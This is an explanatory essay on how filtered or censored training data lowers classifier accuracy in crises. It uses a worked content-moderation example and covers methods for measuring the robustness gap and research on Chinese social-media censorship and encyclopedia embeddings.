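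In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner find that even under much stronger assumptions about how the source and target relate, the number of items an algorithm needs can increase without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also find settings in which most of those items can be unlabelled items from the target, which are usually easier to get.

These worst-case results rule out a guarantee based only on filtered labels and unlabelled crisis messages. A classifier may still do well in a particular crisis, depending on facts about the region that somebody has to establish separately.

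### When the rule carries over

Accuracy falls least when the same features signal a violation inside and outside the removed region. If the service's rules forbid publishing people's home addresses, an address looks much the same in a message about a protest as in one about a football match. A classifier trained under filter A could learn to recognise addresses from ordinary messages alone. If it then labelled 95% of sensitive messages correctly, its accuracy would fall by only 0.9 points in the crisis. Blum and Stangl likewise observe that if the best rule for the advantaged group were also best for their other group, developers could learn it from the advantaged group's data, and the filter would not matter.

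*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) formalizes this argument. Maximum likelihood, the principle behind most classifier training, selects the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. If some setting of the model's parameters gives the true probability of each label for every input, then plain maximum likelihood on the source data is optimal under covariate shift, meaning that no other method has a better worst case. The paper argues that this assumption suits modern practice because large models are flexible enough to represent almost any true rule.

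Even an optimal classifier can still perform poorly, though. A very flexible model has many parameter settings that agree on ordinary messages but differ on sensitive ones, and under filter A they all fit the training data equally well. The rule carries over to sensitive messages only if the surviving data vary enough to determine it and the classifier relies on features that mean the same thing in those messages. A service that mostly removes spam from ordinary topics and incitement from the sensitive one can't count on that.

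### When a pretrained model fills the gap

Many developers now start with a model already trained on a large general collection and *fine-tune* it, which means they continue training it on their own labelled examples. In the logistic regression result, this replaces arbitrary initial weights with weights learned from the general collection. The developers' examples override these weights within the subspace those examples cover, but the weights still affect predictions outside it.

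Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether real image classifiers behave the same way. Among 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, accuracy on ImageNet closely predicted accuracy on altered test sets. They then measured how far 55 pretrained models exceeded the predicted accuracy. Some exceeded it by a wide margin on sketches of the same objects, but none by more than 1.8 points on a newer set of photographs much like the originals.

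In their controlled experiments, which separate the causes more clearly, pretraining helped substantially when the test images had an unfamiliar colour tint or were upside down. It made almost no difference when the training images had a tint that misleadingly matched their labels, or when the label frequencies changed. Pretraining could therefore help a good deal with filter A, which leaves a hole in the training data, but very little with filter C, which leaves 460 misleading examples. Filter A may do less harm to a pretrained model than filter C, even though it removes more evidence. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, similarly expect language models to cope well with covariate shift but not with wrong labels.

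The pretrained model can make up for the removed items only if its own training data included similar ones. CLIP, a model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web, does well on drawings and paintings, and many researchers took this as a sign that it could extrapolate from photographs. One study removed near-copies of the test images from the training data and found that CLIP still did well. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) later found that at least 6.4% of that cleaned dataset still consisted of drawings, paintings and similar images.

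To filter out the whole category of renderings, they then labelled 19,000 web images by hand, trained a classifier to separate photographs from renderings, and used it to assemble 57 million photographs. CLIP models trained only on this set did noticeably worse on drawings and paintings. Some renderings probably remained in the set, so a perfect filter might have lowered accuracy further. Much of what had looked like extrapolation came from training on similar images.

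A pretrained model would help the messaging service if its original training text included enough varied discussion of the sensitive topic to show how rule-breaking messages differ from harmless ones. If that text came from websites where the same moderators had been deleting posts, it would be missing the same kinds of messages as the service's own data.

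## Measuring the robustness gap

Theory can't settle how well a particular classifier will cope when the removed region grows, so someone has to train it and test it. The number to measure is the *robustness gap*, a model's accuracy on unfiltered status-quo data minus its accuracy on crisis data. To separate the filter's effect from the difficulty of the crisis items, researchers also measure the gap of a *reference model*, the same classifier trained on the same number of items without the filter. Then:

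loss due to filtering = filtered model's robustness gap − reference model's robustness gap

Measuring the gap requires at least one past crisis with a nearly complete record. Researchers can then simulate the filter on the training data, using the retention rates they estimated for the real one.

### Setting up the comparison

Researchers should write down what counts as the crisis before they see any results. They can date it by an outside event, such as the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008 for a model of loan defaults. Otherwise, they can easily pick the period that gives the most striking result. For example, under filter C, which removes 90% of the violations on the sensitive topic, the messaging service's classifier would lose 5.8 points in a week when that topic made up 20% of messages and 34.8 points on a day when it made up 70%.

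The event also has to involve the removed region. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström et al., 2026) distinguishes harmful shifts from benign ones, in which the inputs change but the model does about as well as before. A football final, for example, could greatly change what people write about without making the sensitive topic more common.

Next, before any filtering, researchers randomly split the status-quo data into a training half and a test half. Suppose each half contains 10,000 messages in the usual proportions. The test half is the unfiltered status-quo test set. Filtering a copy of it produces the filtered test set, the only one the service's developers would normally have. The crisis test set consists of unfiltered messages from the chosen period.

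Annotators should label all three sets by the same rules. If they become stricter during the protests, part of the measured gap will come from the change in standards. Mixing ordinary and crisis messages in the same batches reduces this risk, and so does hiding the dates, although an annotator may need the date to recognise sarcasm. Having two people label some of the same messages shows whether they disagree more often about crisis messages. If they do, even an excellent classifier would score lower on those messages. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) used test sets that people had thoroughly reviewed, so that an ideal classifier would have no substantial gap.

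Filter C keeps 9,460 of the 10,000 training messages, so the reference model is trained on a random 9,460 of the same 10,000. If the classifiers start from a pretrained model, both must start from the same one. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) warns that information can leak from supposedly unseen test data, a risk that standard protocols ignore when they don't account for pretraining. A model whose pretraining data covered the protests would probably make both gaps look smaller than they would be in the next crisis.

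Developers also choose settings, such as how long to train. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method for handling unfamiliar data is incomplete without a rule for choosing these settings. It also found that carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as the specialised methods it tested. For a fair measurement, evaluators should choose the filtered model's settings using only filtered data, since its developers would have nothing else. This may itself reduce accuracy. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that when the data used for choosing settings contained very few examples from a minority group, the scores overstated performance and sometimes led to the wrong choice of setting.

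Pramanick, Beck and colleagues (2022) made a similar comparison using tweets from disasters in *The challenges of temporal alignment on Twitter during crises*. They divided each event into an earlier and a later half. One model learned only from earlier tweets, while a control model learned from the same number of tweets, half of them later ones. Both were tested on the same later tweets, so any difference in their scores isn't due to harder test items. The measure was F1, which combines the share of relevant tweets a model finds with the share of the tweets it flags that are relevant. On 22,000 tweets from around Hurricane Sandy in 2012, the control model scored 87.7 and the model trained only on earlier tweets scored 81.2, a difference of 6.5 points. The experiment can't give a robustness gap because it didn't include a test on ordinary tweets.

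*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap differently, for models that predict how road users will move. In one benchmark, it withholds from training the 15% of driving scenes most relevant to safety and compares each model with a version trained on a random split. But it scores that version on its own random split, so the comparison mixes the effect of the missing training scenes with the difficulty of the withheld ones. Scoring both models on the same test sets separates the two.

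### The gap under filter C

For the messaging service, the filtered model lets every message through, and the reference model flags every message on the sensitive topic. Their accuracies are:

| | Filtered status quo | Unfiltered status quo | Crisis | Robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 97.5% | 92.2% | 74.8% | 17.4 points |
| Reference model | 93.9% | 94.2% | 82.8% | 11.4 points |

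Filtering accounts for 6 points of the 17.4-point loss (17.4 − 11.4). The other 11.4 points come from the difficulty of the crisis messages, since even the reference model classifies only 60% of sensitive messages correctly.

During the crisis, the filtered model is 8 points less accurate than the reference model. It was already 2 points less accurate in ordinary times, and subtracting those leaves the 6 points by which the filter deepens the fall in accuracy. The full 8 points are more relevant to someone deciding whether to pay for complete training data.

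The filtered model scores 3.6 points higher than the reference model on the filtered test set, even though the reference model is better. This happens because the filter has removed most of the violations that the reference model would have caught. A developer with only that test set would probably reject the reference model.

### What accuracy leaves out

The accuracy figures make the filtered model look mediocre in the crisis, but it fails completely at its job, since it doesn't catch a single violation. Other measures make this clearer:

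| | Filtered, status quo | Filtered, crisis | Reference, status quo | Reference, crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0% | 0% | 77% | 95% |
| False-positive rate | 0% | 0% | 4.3% | 21.4% |
| Precision | nothing flagged | nothing flagged | 60% | 60% |
| ROC-AUC | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Estimated share of violations | 3.1% | 6.4% | 7.8% | 25.2% |
| True share of violations | 7.8% | 25.2% | 7.8% | 25.2% |

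*Recall* is the share of violations that the classifier flags. The reference model flags 600 of 780 violations in the status quo and 2,400 of 2,520 in the crisis, so its recall rises while its accuracy falls. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless messages that the classifier flags. It also rises, from 400 of 9,220 to 1,600 of 7,480. *Precision* is the share of flagged messages that are violations.

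In this crisis, the *base rate*, the overall share of violations, rises because people write more about the sensitive topic. A larger share of both violations and harmless messages is then on that topic, where the reference model flags everything. Precision stays at 60% because the topic's violation rate hasn't changed. If the base rate had risen without any change in what violations and harmless messages were like, recall and the false-positive rate would have stayed the same, because each depends on messages with only one of the two labels. Precision would have risen from 60% to 86%, and accuracy would have fallen only to 90.9%.

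Whether the reference model is better therefore depends partly on how bad each kind of error is. In the crisis it catches 2,400 more violations than the filtered model, but it also flags 1,600 harmless messages about a protest. Accuracy gives both kinds of error equal weight. A service that considered a wrongful removal twice as bad as a missed violation would do better with the filtered model.

ROC-AUC measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless message, with ties counting as half. The filtered model estimates a 13% chance of a violation for sensitive messages and 2% for ordinary ones, while the reference model estimates 60% and 2%. Both models rank sensitive messages above ordinary ones, so their ROC-AUC is identical, and a study that reported only ROC-AUC would find no loss from filtering. Like recall, ROC-AUC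 stays the same when only the base rate changes.

Comparing how well the models rank messages is still useful for diagnosis. If two models rank messages equally well but differ in accuracy, the difference comes from the cut-off for flagging. A classifier that reads the full text could also lose ranking ability, for example if the filter removed a coded phrase that marks violations.

A classifier is *calibrated* if, for example, about 60% of the messages it gives a 60% chance of being violations are violations. The reference model is calibrated before and during the crisis, because the violation rate for each topic stays the same. The filtered model underestimates the number of violations by a factor of about 2.5 before the crisis and 4 during it. A pure change in base rate would make even the reference model miscalibrated, because a message with the same features would then be more likely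 to be a violation.

Measures can also move in opposite directions for reasons that have little to do with the model. In one of Navarro and colleagues' benchmarks, models' errors were roughly 20% larger on average on the withheld scenes, but their rate of predicted collisions fell by 22%. The benchmark removes background vehicles from those scenes, so there was probably less for them to collide with.

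### How many labels and training runs

With *n* independently sampled items and an accuracy of *a*, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n) to either side of *a*. At 75% accuracy, 1,800 labelled crisis items give a margin of plus or minus 2 points, and halving that margin takes four times as many items.

The loss due to filtering is less certain because it combines four accuracies. When two models label the same items, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating the difference between them on each item, then the standard error of those differences. A message scores 1 if only the reference model is right, −1 if only the filtered model is right, and 0 otherwise. In the crisis, 24% of messages score 1 and 16% score −1. With 1,800 messages in each test set, the reference model's advantage is 8 ± 2.9 points in the crisis and 2 ± 1.5 points in the status quo,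 so the loss due to filtering is 6 ± 3.2 points. This is enough to conclude that filtering made the fall in accuracy larger, but not to say precisely how much larger. Narrowing the interval to ± 2 points would take about 4,700 messages in each set.

Pairing usually makes the interval much narrower. According to *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology* (2026), the interval for a single model's score can be ten times as wide as the interval for the difference between two closely related models. The two models in this example, however, disagree about every sensitive message, so one is right exactly when the other is wrong. Treating their crisis scores as independent would give an interval of plus or minus 2.7 points, which is slightly too narrow.

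Researchers with little money for labelling can label only messages on which the two models disagree, since the others don't affect the difference in accuracy. They can find these messages without labels by comparing the models' predictions. If a large unlabelled sample shows that the models disagree on 40% of crisis messages, labelling 1,800 of those instead of 1,800 random messages narrows the interval for the crisis difference from 2.9 points to 1.8. Researchers still need a random sample to estimate each model's accuracy.

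Crisis messages often come in threads or as near copies of one another, so they provide less information than the same number of independent messages. If the 1,800 messages came in groups of ten, and results within a group had a correlation of 0.3, they would provide only as much information as about 490 independent messages. The interval would widen from plus or minus 2 points to almost plus or minus 4. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a formula for the standard error of a difference when items come in groups.

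None of these intervals account for randomness in training. Two runs on the same data can produce different classifiers because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) changed only these random factors and found that scores varied about twice as much as the 3.4-point sampling error for a 1,000-item test would suggest. By contrast, in *Beyond Differences* (2026), which compares methods for predicting a treatment's effect, the choice of test items typically accounted for 70% to 88% of the variance, depending on the measure. Researchers therefore have to measure both sources of error for their own classifier.

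*When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026), a study of deepfake detectors, combines them in one formula. With three training runs for each of models A and B,

SE² = V + s²_A/3 + s²_B/3

where *V* is the variance due to sampling test items, which the study estimates by repeatedly resampling them, and *s²* is the variance between a model's runs. Suppose each model's robustness gap varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. The loss due to filtering would then be 6 ± 4.9 points after three runs of each model, and 6 ± 3.7 points after ten.

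Researchers should also save every individual prediction. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) could not run a paired test for one comparison because an earlier version of the software had saved only the overall scores.

### Varying the strength of the filter

A single comparison leaves open whether some accident of the data produced the difference. Repeating it with a series of filter strengths gives a stronger test. Each filtered model needs its own reference model of equal training size, and the loss should be about zero when the filter removes nothing. This table varies the share of violations on the sensitive topic that survive:

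| Violations kept | Violation rate learned for the topic | Crisis accuracy | Loss due to filtering | Estimated share of violations in the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 82.8% | 0 points | 25.2% |
| 70% | 51% | 82.8% | 0 points | 21.7% |
| 60% | 47% | 74.8% | 6 points | 20.1% |
| 10% | 13% | 74.8% | 6 points | 6.4% |
| 0% | 0% | 74.8% | 6 points | 1.2% |

Accuracy drops all at once, when the classifier's decision on the sensitive topic flips. A researcher who tested only the 100% and 70% filter settings would conclude that the filter was harmless, and one who tested only 60% and 10% might think its strength didn't matter. The estimated share of violations falls at every step, so measuring calibration can reveal a problem before accuracy drops.

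Experiments that strengthen a misleading cue in the training data give smoother curves. A filter can strengthen such a cue by removing the examples that contradict it. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulated objects with a reliable feature, shape, and an unreliable one, colour. Colour matched the label with probability *p* in training and 1 − *p* in the shifted test. As *p* increased from 0.5 to 0.98, training accuracy rose towards 99% and accuracy on the shifted test fell to 14%. A classifier that used only shape stayed near 85% on both. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) reports the same divergence in a vehicle detector. Strengthening the link between colour and vehicle type from 0.75 to 0.9 raised the score for trucks by 4.2% on a test set with the same bias and lowered it by 21% on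 an unbiased one.

### Mistakes and how they show

Some mistakes in the design change the answer completely. Under filter C, they would give these results, in points:

| | Filtered model's gap | Reference model's gap | Apparent loss due to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct measurement | 17.4 | 11.4 | 6 |
| Filtered test set used for the status quo | 22.7 | 11.1 | 11.6 |
| Both test sets filtered | 2.1 | 15.8 | about −14 |
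| Crisis labels from a model trained under filter C | −7.8 | 34.2 | −42 |

It is easy to filter both test sets by mistake, because moderators may also have been deleting messages during the crisis. The filter then removes most of the violations that the filtered model would have missed, so the model appears to score 95.4%. One warning sign is a loss due to filtering that is well below zero, which would mean that removing data had helped. Another is a test set with suspiciously few violations. Here, violations make up 4.6% of the surviving crisis messages but 25.2% of all crisis messages.

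Using a model to label thousands of crisis messages saves time but can hide the accuracy loss. A model trained under filter C would label every message harmless, so the filtered model would appear to be right 100% of the time and the reference model 60%. Labelling a few hundred sensitive messages by hand would expose the problem. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) describes a related danger in training, where misleading cues produce wrong automatic labels and the errors then spread.

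Using a model to choose test items distorts results more subtly. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that one classifier, a ResNet-50, got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than that classifier on ordinary photographs scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while among more accurate models, scores rose steeply with accuracy on ordinary photographs. The sharp bend in the results comes from how the test items were chosen, not from a sudden gain in robustness.

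Unequal training sizes usually make the filter look worse than it is, because the reference model benefits from extra examples as well as from the kinds of messages the filter removed. With filter C the difference is only 540 messages, but a filter that removed half the data could cause a serious error in the measured gap. To check whether size affects accuracy, researchers can train a second reference model on the complete data. If it does noticeably better than the equal-sized one, researchers who used only the larger model for comparison would have attributed the effect of size to the filter.

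Finally, results from one crisis don't necessarily apply to others. Pramanick and colleagues tested a method for making classifiers less sensitive to the passage of time. On the Hurricane Sandy tweets, it reduced the difference between the control model and the other from 6.5 points to 4.6. In two collections covering other events, it beat the standard model on only 10 of 26 events and 4 of 19. They attribute this partly to small datasets and partly to the use of keywords to collect the tweets, which is itself a kind of filter.

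Researchers making a claim about crises in general should treat each crisis as one observation, however many messages it contains. If the loss due to filtering in five crises were 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 points, the estimated average loss would be 6 ± 3.9 points (95% confidence interval), even if researchers had measured each loss perfectly.

### Effective robustness and the debate over ordinary accuracy

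Research on image classifiers has a closely related measure. Taori and colleagues compare a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on a shifted test set with one that falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher accuracy after the shift, but it also loses far more. To judge robustness separately from ordinary accuracy, they plotted the accuracy of 78 standard models before and after a shift and fitted a line. A model's *effective robustness* is

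ρ = accuracy after the shift − accuracy the line predicts from the model's ordinary accuracy

To apply this to a filter, researchers would train unfiltered models of varying quality, fit the line, and measure how far below it the filtered model falls. If unfiltered models with 92.2% accuracy in the status quo typically scored 80% in the crisis, the filtered model's effective robustness would be 74.8 − 80, or −5.2 points. The reference model used to calculate the loss due to filtering is more accurate to begin with, and its gap might differ for that reason alone. Effective robustness accounts for this difference but requires training many more models. Taori and colleagues pair effective robustness with *relative robustness*, the change in accuracy on the shifted test set when developers alter a model. For filter C, that is the 8-point deficit in the crisis.

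The result depends on which ordinary test set researchers use. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. Each group looked more robust when they measured ordinary accuracy on the other group's dataset. A model tends to score lower on a test set that doesn't match its training data, which makes its drop in accuracy on shifted data look smaller. They propose predicting shifted accuracy from the scores on both ordinary test sets together. The filtered and reference models also have different training data, which is a good reason to report both status-quo scores.

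For most of the models that Taori and colleagues tested, ordinary accuracy predicted shifted accuracy very well. Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line", and if it held everywhere, developers could choose the model with the best ordinary score. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) dispute how far it extends. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, they argue that most popular benchmarks show the pattern because their shifts don't make misleading cues harmful. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model that recognised collapsed lungs partly by the chest tubes doctors insert after diagnosis. Testing the model on images from a new hospital can reveal that fault only if those images break the link between tubes and disease. The researchers recommend building benchmarks from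 natural interventions such as a pandemic.

Averages can also hide the problem. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025), Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched shifted test sets for groups of items on which models with better ordinary accuracy did worse. They found such groups covering about half of a collection of online comments and three quarters of a collection of chest X-rays. They selected the groups for this pattern, but it also held on models they hadn't used in the search, and neither random selections nor the most frequently misclassified items showed it. The results establish that large groups of this kind exist, though the items in a real crisis need not come from them.

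Results from 2026 differ on whether models that do better on familiar data also do better after a shift. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested nine pretrained models for tabular data and found that those with better ordinary scores still tended to do better after a shift. How far scores fell depended mainly on the kind of shift. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) trained text classifiers on data with misleading cues, some of them created by selection bias, and then reversed the cues in the test. In all nine set-ups, a method designed to ignore unstable cues was less accurate than ordinary training when tested on familiar data, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, but more accurate after the reversal, by 6.9 to 58.1 points.

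Ordinary accuracy therefore seems a reasonable guide when a shift leaves the useful cues intact, but a poor one when it reverses them. At the messaging service, the unfiltered status-quo test correctly predicts that the reference model will do better in the crisis, while the filtered test predicts that it will do worse.

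## The test case of censorship on Chinese social media

Chinese censors want to catch forbidden posts automatically, especially during unrest, but decades of deletion and self-censorship have kept many such posts out of the data available to train a classifier. Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, tested how much this harms the classifier. Yang called the problem the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma" in a 2023 working paper, and a version presented in 2025 was titled *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*.

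### Yang's experiment

Yang took about 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese service like Twitter, and used a model from a Chinese social media company to score how politically sensitive each was. Yang compared the accuracy of AI censorship at different levels of prior repression, in ordinary times and in crises.

Accuracy fell as repression increased. The drop was larger in a crisis, according to the 2023 abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). Farrell reports that training on more posts of the same kind improved accuracy only negligibly, as expected when a bigger sample goes through the same filter. Adding posts on similar subjects by Chinese-language Twitter users improved accuracy significantly.

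Yang's abstracts and Farrell's article give the direction of these effects but no accuracy figures, so they don't show how much accuracy drops. In the abstract of the dissertation *Automating Autocracy*, Yang concludes that authoritarian politics can increase AI's usefulness for repression as well as limit it, which is a more cautious conclusion than the phrase "dictator's dilemma" might suggest.

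At the messaging service, filter C lowered accuracy by 6 points more in the crisis than in ordinary times. If repression likewise lowers the accuracy of Yang's classifiers more in a crisis, their loss due to filtering is above zero, though we can't tell how large it is without figures.

### What people write when they are afraid

Yang's explanation relies on *preference falsification*, the economist Timur Kuran's term for publicly expressing views one doesn't privately hold. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gives a famous example. In late 1989, Romania's communist ruler, Nicolae Ceauşescu, spoke to a crowd that Party officials had assembled in Bucharest. Crowds in the same square had cheered him before, but this one jeered, and he and his wife were dead within four days.

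Self-censorship keeps posts out of the data, as when somebody stays quiet about a strike, while preference falsification adds insincere posts, such as false praise for the government's handling of it. Insincere praise misleads a ruler who wants to know what people think. It is less of a problem for a censor, because praise is allowed whatever its author believes, so "harmless" is the correct label. A censorship classifier loses accuracy mainly because people never wrote the criticism it needed to learn from, although a lot of insincere praise also makes criticism look rarer.

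Yang argues that people reveal their true preferences in a crisis. The COVID-19 outbreak of 2020 offers a partial test of this claim. *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* (Chang, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) tracked the use of two websites that China blocks. When the authorities locked down Wuhan, the number of Twitter users posting with a location in China immediately rose 1.4-fold, and about 320,000 new users in China joined because of the crisis. Views of Chinese-language Wikipedia rose from 12.8 million a day in December 2019 to 13.9 million a day during the lockdown.

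This reading also covered politically sensitive subjects. Chang and colleagues found disproportionate increases in views of pages that China had singled out for blocking before 2015, and of pages about current officials and past leaders. Wikipedia use also grew in Germany, Italy, Iran and Russia during the outbreak, but they found no comparable shift toward politically sensitive pages.

The crisis changed what people in China wanted to read but apparently had less effect on what they wrote. When the researchers analysed only the content of tweets, they found no effect of the crisis in either direction, according to UCLA Luskin, the public affairs school where one of them works. Some people who posted nothing political still followed foreign news outlets, activists from Hong Kong or Taiwan, or Chinese citizen journalists, and a classifier applied to their posts would have detected nothing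 unusual.

This weakens Yang's premise but doesn't refute it. The evidence comes from an epidemic rather than an uprising, and people who had already got around a block to use Twitter aren't typical of Weibo users. A closer test would compare what the same people posted on Weibo before and during the lockdown, including posts that the censors later deleted.

People can also protest without writing anything forbidden. In November 2022, demonstrators against China's COVID restrictions held up blank sheets of paper (Anastasopoulos and Lian, *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, 2026). If a classifier let pictures of blank paper through, the cause would be concept shift, not the repression of earlier posts.

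One reader who commented on Farrell's article denied that people express their true opinions in a crisis, even in a revolution. Farrell grants that what people "really think" becomes less clear the more closely one examines it. The accuracy result doesn't depend on settling this, because even if people in an angry crowd exaggerate to fit in, the censors still face a mass of posts unlike those in their training data. Sincerity matters far more to a ruler who wants to use the posts as an opinion poll.

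### What the experiment can establish

A company's model scored the posts in Yang's experiment, so accuracy there means agreement with that model, which may differ from the judgement of human censors. In *AI-tocracy*, Cao, Li and Yue (2025) studied an automated censorship system sold by a leading Chinese internet company and found a "notable gap" between its decisions and human ones. They argue that its main strength is sorting information and profiling users on a large scale. Yang's scores may come from a different system, but a similar gap would not be surprising.

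Errors in the scores could bias the result in either direction. The company presumably trained its model on censored posts too, so the model may miss the same kinds of criticism as the classifiers that Yang tested. At the messaging service, labels from a model trained under filter C made the filtered classifier appear perfectly accurate in the crisis. Such errors would tend to hide a loss due to filtering, but Yang still found a loss.

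But the company might have built a model that flags anything on a sensitive subject, since letting a forbidden post through could get it into trouble. If such a model labelled every message on the sensitive topic a violation, the loss due to filtering at the messaging service would appear to be 30 points instead of 6. The reference model also flags the whole topic, so it would seem to make no mistakes there. Labelling a few hundred crisis posts by hand would show which of these errors is more serious.

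Simulated removal is also an imperfect stand-in for self-censorship. Farrell describes part of Yang's work as simulations, and any removal that Yang simulated came on top of existing self-censorship. Yang's least filtered classifier is therefore not a true reference model, and using it as the baseline could hide much of the loss. At the messaging service, if a researcher started with data that had already lost 40% of the violations on the sensitive topic and then removed more, they would find no further loss of accuracy, although the true loss is 6 points.

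People who fear punishment also disguise what they write. Law's article for the Carnegie Endowment describes a constant supply of new homophones, puns, euphemisms and cultural references. Deleting posts from a dataset can't reproduce this disguise. Disguised posts give a classifier useful examples if censors recognise the code, but otherwise they enter the training data as harmless and train the classifier to accept that code. Simulated deletion could therefore overstate or understate the loss of accuracy.

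The comparison isolates the effect of repression only if the training sets were otherwise alike, above all in size. If adding many censored posts barely changes accuracy, as in the more-data result, a modest difference in the number of training posts can't explain much of the drop. Differences in subject matter are harder to rule out, and a result from one platform in one country may not carry over to others. The direction of the effect fits the theory well and seems likely to be right, but its size is still uncertain.

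### A comparison of two encyclopedias

In an earlier study, *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) compared two existing bodies of text, one censored and one not, so they didn't need to simulate a filter. Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia run by the Chinese company Baidu, reviews every edit before publication and makes editors register their real names. On subjects such as national leaders, it accepts only government media as sources. When Yang and Roberts tried to create an entry on the "June Fourth Movement", the protests of 1989, the site returned an error. Chinese-language Wikipedia publishes edits immediately, but China has blocked all of it since May 2015. Baidu Baike has about 16 times as many entries.

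The comparison used *word embeddings*, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words found in similar contexts have similar lists. Developers often build classifiers on embeddings trained on an encyclopedia. Yang and Roberts took embeddings that other researchers had trained on each encyclopedia with the same algorithm. They measured whether the words for a political concept were closer to words for stability and prosperity or to words for chaos and decline.

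| Concept | Baidu Baike compared with Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Collective action | −0.66 |
| Freedom | −0.62 |
| Democracy | −0.50 |
| Elections | −0.27 |
| Surveillance | +0.09 |
| Chinese Communist Party | +1.05 |

Negative numbers mean Baidu Baike's embeddings are less favourable to the concept. The differences for elections and surveillance are small enough to be due to chance.

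Names of dissidents and activists gave contradictory results. They were much less favourable in Baidu Baike by this measure (−0.91), but not by a second one based on a general dictionary of positive and negative words (+0.50). Yang and Roberts suspect that Baidu Baike contains too little about these people for their names to have a clear association. Wikipedia had more pages than Baidu Baike linking to two thirds of the 18 people they checked, though it is much smaller. When filtering removes a region of the data, we should expect very little evidence there and erratic results.

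Yang and Roberts next trained classifiers to label news headlines as positive or negative, using the same labelled headlines each time and changing only the embeddings. They tested the classifiers on thousands of headlines that contained politically loaded words. The best type of classifier was right 82.8% of the time with Baidu Baike's embeddings and 81.6% with Wikipedia's. The other two types were also slightly more accurate with Baidu Baike's.

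The errors were different, however. With Baidu Baike's embeddings, all three types of classifier rated headlines about freedom and collective action more negatively, and headlines about people the Party admires more positively. One classifier gave a negative label to a headline in which Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, hoped that Hong Kong could enjoy democracy as Taiwan does.

The accuracy figures suggest that censored data doesn't always make a classifier less accurate in a crisis. Every test headline contained a sensitive word, so the test set resembled crisis data in that respect, yet the classifier that used the censored source was no less accurate overall. Baidu Baike's greater size may have made up for its gaps. The classifiers also learned the task from the same labelled headlines, so the censorship affected only their starting point. Yang and Roberts say they can't separate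 the effect of censorship from other differences between the encyclopedias. Anyone repeating Yang's later experiment should still report errors by topic, since a classifier can become too harsh on one topic and too lenient on another without any change in its total score.

### How much uncensored posts from abroad can help

Farrell takes the Twitter result as evidence that authoritarian governments depend on freer countries for accurate information. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, likewise argue that data from democracies are valuable to AI used for repression. Law is more doubtful, because political discussion inside China often differs sharply in language and style from posts on Western platforms, and coded speech on Weibo or WeChat may not resemble anything on Twitter.

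The two sides differ mainly in emphasis. Farrell also says that the uncensored conversation abroad differs from the one Chinese citizens would have if nobody censored them. Farrell can cite an experiment, while Law has a plausible argument about the posts for which outside data would be least useful. Tweets can show a classifier how people criticise a government openly, but they may contain few examples of a pun that Weibo users invented last month to get past the censors.

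An easy test of this would be to score the classifier separately on crisis posts that criticise openly and on posts that use coded language. If outside data helped only with the first group, its value would depend on how openly people write in a crisis. It might help most in a large uprising, when many people stop using coded language, and least in the tense weeks beforehand. The 2020 outbreak is also a reason for caution. It brought many more people in China onto Twitter, but the content of tweets showed no effect of the crisis, so the new users may not have added much criticism for a classifier to learn from.

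### Removing criticism and adding praise

A government can also change training data by adding text. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models. They looked for newspaper articles that followed a script from the Chinese government and for articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. About 3.1 million documents, 1.64% of the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, shared long sequences of words with this material. That is roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

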